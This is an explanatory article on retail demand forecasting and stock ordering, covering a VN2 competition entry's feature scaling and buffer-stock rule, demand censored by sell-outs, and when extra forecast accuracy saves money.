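Szabłowski divided each series' sales and lag features by its approximate annual sales to keep best-sellers from dominating training. A rise of 5 units then counts as large for a product that sells 2 a week and small for one that sells 80. Szabłowski also gave rows from the latest year a weight of 1, those from the year before 0.5, and so on.

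The ordering rule first uses the forecasts for the next two weeks to estimate what will be left when the new order arrives. It then sets a target for the third week:

$$B=\hat D+z\,\phi\sqrt{\hat D}$$

The costs give a level of 1/(1 + 0.2) = 83%, so $z$ is 0.967. Szabłowski chose the factor $\phi$ by minimising the simulated cost on past weeks. Take a store with 10 units on hand, deliveries of 4 and 6 on the way, and forecasts of 8, 7 and 9. It should have 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 units left after the first week and 6 + 6 − 7 = 5 after the second. With $\phi=1$ the target for the third week is 9 + 0.967 × 3 = 11.9, so the store orders 11.9 − 5 = 6.9, rounded to 7.

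The total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the official benchmark's €4,334. The benchmark combined a seasonally weighted average of the last 13 weeks with a rule that keeps four weeks of demand covered. The winner changed both the forecast and the rule, and Szabłowski did not run either change alone, so it is not known how much each contributed to the 13.2% reduction.

The rule probably contributed. An order has to cover three weeks, so four weeks of cover leaves a buffer of about one week's sales, or 36 units for a product that sells 36 a week. The winner's formula gives that product a buffer of 6 units with $\phi=1$ and 17 with $\phi=3$. Theodorou and Spiliotis simulated stock on M5 data in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (2023) and found that better accuracy generally lowered inventory costs, but that improving the stock policy could save more. Theodorou, Spiliotis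 and Assimakopoulos add in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (2025) that the link between accuracy and cost may often be weak and depends on the products, the policy and the costs.

VN2 also gives little evidence of how tree-based models compare with other models. Szabłowski compared CatBoost with LightGBM and a random forest on the same features, but published no scores for them and did not mention testing a neural network.

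### When the data record the shortage

Statisticians call demand censored when a sell-out hides part of it. *Where Did the Demand Go?*, a classroom game about ordering, teaches that a company that ignores this censoring underestimates its lost sales.

Recorded sales understate demand most when the store holds little buffer stock, so the error is largest where service is already poor. If demand is Poisson with a mean of 6 pots a day and the store starts each day with 6, it records average sales of only 5.0. If it then stocks 5, the average falls to 4.5. If it starts each day with 8 pots, the recorded average is 5% too low, and with 10 it is about 1% too low.

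Censoring also distorts accuracy tests. If customers want 7 pots and the store has only 4, it records 4 sales. A model that forecasts 7 then has an error of 3, while one that forecasts 4 because it has learned from past shortages has no error. None of the nine data sets that Iyer and Dabbeeru used records stock, so their scores cannot distinguish a model that forecasts demand from one that forecasts sales limited by stock.

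The VN2 data flagged weeks in which an item was unavailable, about 10.6% of the records, and sales in those weeks were always zero. Szabłowski treated these zeros as missing, both as targets and in the lag features. He then filled the gaps in the features with typical values, because CatBoost might otherwise have learned to split on whether a value was missing.

Dropping records is safe for days when the shelf was empty from the start, but dropping days when the item sold out can make the demand estimate too low, because those are the busy days. With a mean demand of 6 pots and a stock of 8, the average over days that did not sell out is 4.9 pots, 18% below the true mean. Keeping the sold-out days reduces the error to 5%.

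A better correction tells the model that demand was at least as high as sales. For a Poisson forecast $\mu$ and a day that sold out at $s$ units, the loss becomes $-\log P(D\ge s)$, with the gradient

$$-\frac{P(D=s-1)}{P(D\ge s)}$$

This gradient is always negative, so a sold-out day can only push the forecast up. If the forecast is 6 units and the item sold out after 4, the ordinary Poisson loss has a gradient of 1 − 4/6 = +0.33 and lowers the forecast, whereas the corrected loss has a gradient of −0.11 and raises it slightly. LightGBM and XGBoost both accept custom losses like this one. The correction needs reliable records of when the item sold out.

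It is still unclear how much such corrections save. Szabłowski did not separately test the treatment of missing weeks and lists explicit models of censored demand as a possible improvement. The correction works with both trees and neural networks, so it gives neither an obvious advantage.

### When the choice of model changes the money

A tuned neural network and a tuned tree model usually differ by a few percent on ordinary store sales. For slow sellers and products in large packs, most of that difference disappears when orders are rounded. For fast sellers that a store can order singly, it can produce worthwhile savings. If 3% less error saves 2 pence per item per delivery, then 200 such items in 300 stores with two deliveries a week would save about £125,000 a year. That might pay for an analyst, but it assumes that the whole accuracy gain reaches the orders. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's simulation,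 only about half of the gain from averaging two models did.

Better accuracy is worth more for promotions, warehouse orders and fresh food with frequent deliveries, because quantities are large or mistakes are expensive. Trees are a good choice there if they use the promotion plan better than the alternative does, and a neural network or pretrained model is worth testing on the same weeks.

Large biases matter far more than small differences in accuracy. If the yoghurt forecast were 12 pots instead of 18, the 83% level would be 15, and the expected cost per delivery would rise from 66 pence to £1.83. In the worst case, LightGBM's item label caused a shortfall of about this size on unseen items. Correcting such a bias would avoid most of the loss without switching to another model.

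A retailer can estimate what better accuracy is worth for its own range by simulating a year of deliveries under each model, using its real pack sizes, lead times and opening stock and setting the buffer stock separately for each. The simulation treats recorded sales as demand, so only a trial in live stores would show whether customers find more on the shelf.
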